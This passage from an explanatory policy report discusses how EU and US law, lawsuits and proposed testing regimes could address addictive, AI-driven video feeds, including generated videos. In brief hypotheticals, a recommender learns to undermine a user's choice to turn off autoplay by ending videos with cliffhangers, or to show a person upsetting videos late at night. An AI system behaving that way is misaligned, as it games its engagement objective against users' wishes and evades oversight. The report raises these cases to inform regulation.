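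TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). Both sets of findings are preliminary, and TikTok can examine and challenge the evidence before the Commission makes a final decision.

Officials in the investigation told reporters that they had obtained internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They said they hadn't needed the personalised feed's exact algorithm. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for the tests, but this makes it harder for independent researchers to judge the results.

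The Commission's investigation took more than two years to reach the November findings, and a feed can change many times in that period. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, also criticises the Digital Services Act for relying on platforms' own risk reports without setting clear enough standards. She wants companies to be required to prove that their designs are safe, which would bring the law closer to gambling licensing.

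The Digital Services Act's rules for online platforms might not cover an app that shows only videos generated by the company that runs it. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and spreads it to the public. TikTok would still meet that definition if it added its own generated videos.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, could fill part of that gap. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act's ban on manipulative interfaces would cover any business that deals with consumers online. The ban would therefore cover a companion chatbot even if it never showed one user's content to another.

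Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could then apply to a free feed without proof that the viewer bought something.

Its rules on addictive features are weaker. They cover autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI, but for adults they mainly require companies to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered making companies turn them off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) compares the result to cookie banners, which leave people to protect themselves over and over. Her objection fits the evidence on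 voluntary gambling limits.

A separate clause bans any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. This could matter for a feed that learns to get around a restriction. If people turned off autoplay and the feed then learned to end every video with a cliffhanger, a regulator might argue that the company had undermined that choice. The company could reply that nobody had designed the cliffhangers, and it is unclear which argument would succeed.

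The Commission had proposed another law, the KIDS Act, in September. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. The word "solely" could weaken it considerably, because a company might technically comply by giving a child's stated preferences a tiny weight in its recommendation formula.

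Neither proposal is law. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text for the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after entering into force. The EU's AI Act already bans some manipulative uses of AI, but only those that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

### The American verdicts and settlements

In the United States, much of the pressure has come from lawsuits. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had used YouTube from the age of 6 and Instagram from 11. Her lawyers argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters made the apps a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

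The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70 per cent. The companies had argued that her problems had other causes, including abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. But the jurors only had to find that the apps were a substantial cause. They didn't have to decide whether an app works like a casino, so the verdict is weak evidence for the comparison with slot machines.

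ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google said it would too. In a separate case, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for children. Meta said it would also appeal that verdict.

An award of $6 million is tiny for companies of this size, but about 2,000 related lawsuits were pending. The same award in every case would total $12 billion. Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA* describes the start of the next test case in Los Angeles, against Meta and Snap.

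State governments have obtained much larger sums. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, no access between midnight and 6 am, and an option to use a non-personalised feed (Shahid, 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*). Only a parent can change the two-hour limit, which makes it stricter than TikTok's 60-minute prompt.

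Keller (2026) explains in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that Meta will pay an extra $5 billion under its settlement if the states persuade its rivals to make similar commitments. She has found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. The arrangement could stop teenagers from moving to a less restricted app, but it also gives the states a financial reason to copy terms that Meta negotiated for itself.

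Reason's *Another social media 'addiction' trial starts today* (2026) warns that the legal strategy behind such claims could also work against fast food and religious groups. Gambling companies face similar claims even though they hold licences. FanDuel and DraftKings have asked a court to dismiss a Pennsylvania lawsuit alleging that the companies deliberately fuelled addiction with VIP programmes and rapid bets (Conneller, 2026, *FanDuel, DraftKings Seek to End Lawsuit*). Licensing AI feeds would therefore not necessarily replace lawsuits.

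### Laws on addictive feeds and free speech

California and New York both passed laws on "addictive feeds" in 2024. With some exceptions, they require a parent's consent before a platform can give a minor a feed based on information about the minor or their device. A platform can still show posts from accounts the minor follows.

These laws restrict personalisation, which is easier to identify than compulsive design. But they define an addictive feed as one that recommends media users have generated or shared. A feed made up entirely of videos the company generated could fall outside that definition, even if the company tailored every video to a particular child.

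NetChoice, the trade group that sued over Virginia's time limits, also challenged California's law, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block most of the restrictions on personalised feeds, but it blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. The court said that whether a feed expresses the company's own message depends on how its algorithm works, and that NetChoice hadn't shown the law was unconstitutional in most of its applications.

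In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court found that a platform can be exercising free speech when it selects posts according to its own standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without applying such standards. A system trained purely on viewing time might be such a feed. Generated videos complicate the question, because a court could treat a video as speech even if no person decided its content.

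### Who is responsible for a generated video

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided it by suing over the apps' design rather than users' posts. During the trial, the companies repeatedly objected that the case was straying into content.

The law protects a service only against claims about information from "another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A company's protection should therefore depend on what its system does.

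| What the system does | Who creates the video | Likely strength of the company's protection |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a video that a user uploaded | The user | Strongest, though courts disagree about recommendations |
| Generates a video from a user's request | The user and the company, at least arguably | Uncertain |
| Predicts a viewer's taste and generates a video without a request | The company | Weakest |

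A system like Kuaishou's, which both decides what to make and makes it, would be in the last row if it operated in the United States. Responsibility for an advertisement might be shared, because the advertiser supplies some of the information in it, but an ordinary entertainment video would have no such contributor.

At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated material, though his remark wasn't a ruling. In 2024, a federal appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok*. It held that TikTok's recommendations could be its own speech, and so not protected by Section 230, even though users had made the videos.

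The more companies claim a feed as their own expression to gain free-speech protection, the harder it is for them to say that the material came from someone else.

Losing Section 230 protection wouldn't automatically make a company liable. A viewer would still have to prove, for instance, that the company was negligent and that this caused harm. The company could also raise a First Amendment defence, though it may not succeed early in a case. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat its chatbot's output as protected speech.

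### Testing a feed that keeps changing

A laboratory can test one copy of a slot machine game and learn how every other copy behaves. This is harder with a feed, because two people who open it may see no videos in common, and what each of them sees may change by the next day. Current legal approaches deal with this problem in different ways.

| Route | What outsiders examine | Main difficulty with an adaptive feed |
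|---|---|---|
| Gambling licence | Code, odds and simulated plays before release | The approved version soon goes out of date |
| Digital Services Act | Company documents, data and samples of videos | The feed may have changed by the final decision |
| Digital Fairness Act, as proposed | Whether listed features have an off switch | The system may learn an unlisted tactic |
| Lawsuits | Internal documents and one person's history | Evidence about an old version may say little about the new one |
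| State laws on feeds | Whether a minor's feed uses personal information | They don't examine how gripping the material is |

A checklist works for visible features because they are the same for most users. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes a study that used 55 questions to look for features with addictive potential and found at least 40 of them on both Instagram and TikTok. Such a test can find autoplay in minutes, but it can't detect whether the recommender has learned to show one person upsetting videos late at night.

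A regulator can detect learned behaviour through randomised comparisons of an old version of the feed with a new one, which work even if everyone sees different videos. The company can also keep a small random group of users on the last approved version while the feed continues to change. This would let the regulator compare the current feed with the approved one at any time, although the old version would need maintenance.

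Companies already run such comparisons. Netflix withheld two months of improvements from some subscribers, and TikTok withheld protections against repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10 per cent of its users. According to Martin, the TikTok group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. The missing protections may not have caused his death, but his case shows why safety experiments need independent oversight and why companies should end them early if one version looks dangerous.

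### A test before release

Gambling laboratories approve a particular game. An AI feed keeps learning after it is tested, so it would make more sense to test its engagement objective, which determines what it learns.

The company would give an independent laboratory its full reward formula, including the weights and the measures it uses to choose between versions. The laboratory would then train two copies of the system, one with the current objective and one with the proposed one, for longer than the company planned, to see which tactics emerged. Testing with simulated users could reveal some dangerous tactics before any real person saw them, although the simulations might not respond as people do.

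The next stage would be a trial with adult volunteers. Before it began, they would say how long they wanted to use the feed each day. The laboratory would record these limits without enforcing them, then measure how much of any extra viewing went past them:

unwanted share of extra time = extra minutes past people's own limits ÷ total extra minutes

In this invented example, two new versions increase viewing by the same amount.

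| | Current version | New version A | New version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily viewing | 40 minutes | 44 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Viewing past people's own limits | 8 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Unwanted share of extra time | | 12.5% | 75% |

A company that measured only viewing time would consider A and B equally good. The laboratory would see that most of B's gain came from people watching longer than they intended. The laboratory should also ask volunteers the next day whether they were glad they had watched, because someone might knowingly go past a limit to finish an excellent film.

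The trial would need to be large. If 20 per cent of people regretted their viewing with the current version and 21 per cent with the new one, the laboratory would need about 25,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the same difference among a vulnerable 2 per cent would take 50 times as many people, or about 1.3 million per group, unless the laboratory could identify the vulnerable people in advance. Few laboratories could recruit that many, but Kuaishou has tested a recommender on about 20 million people per group.

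The laboratory could therefore look for large effects before release, and the company could test for smaller ones by releasing the system gradually to random groups of users. The regulator would need access to the raw results and the power to halt the release. The trial should last at least several weeks, because habits take time to form and people may eventually leave an app whose tactics annoy them.

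The regulator would still have to decide how much unwanted use is acceptable. A limit of zero would block almost any successful product, since even a better news service would keep some people up too late. The regulator could instead cap the unwanted share of extra time, with a separate limit for the heaviest users. A company would need a new test whenever it changed the feed's objective. Comparison with a group kept on the approved version would show whether daily retraining had pushed the feed past those limits.
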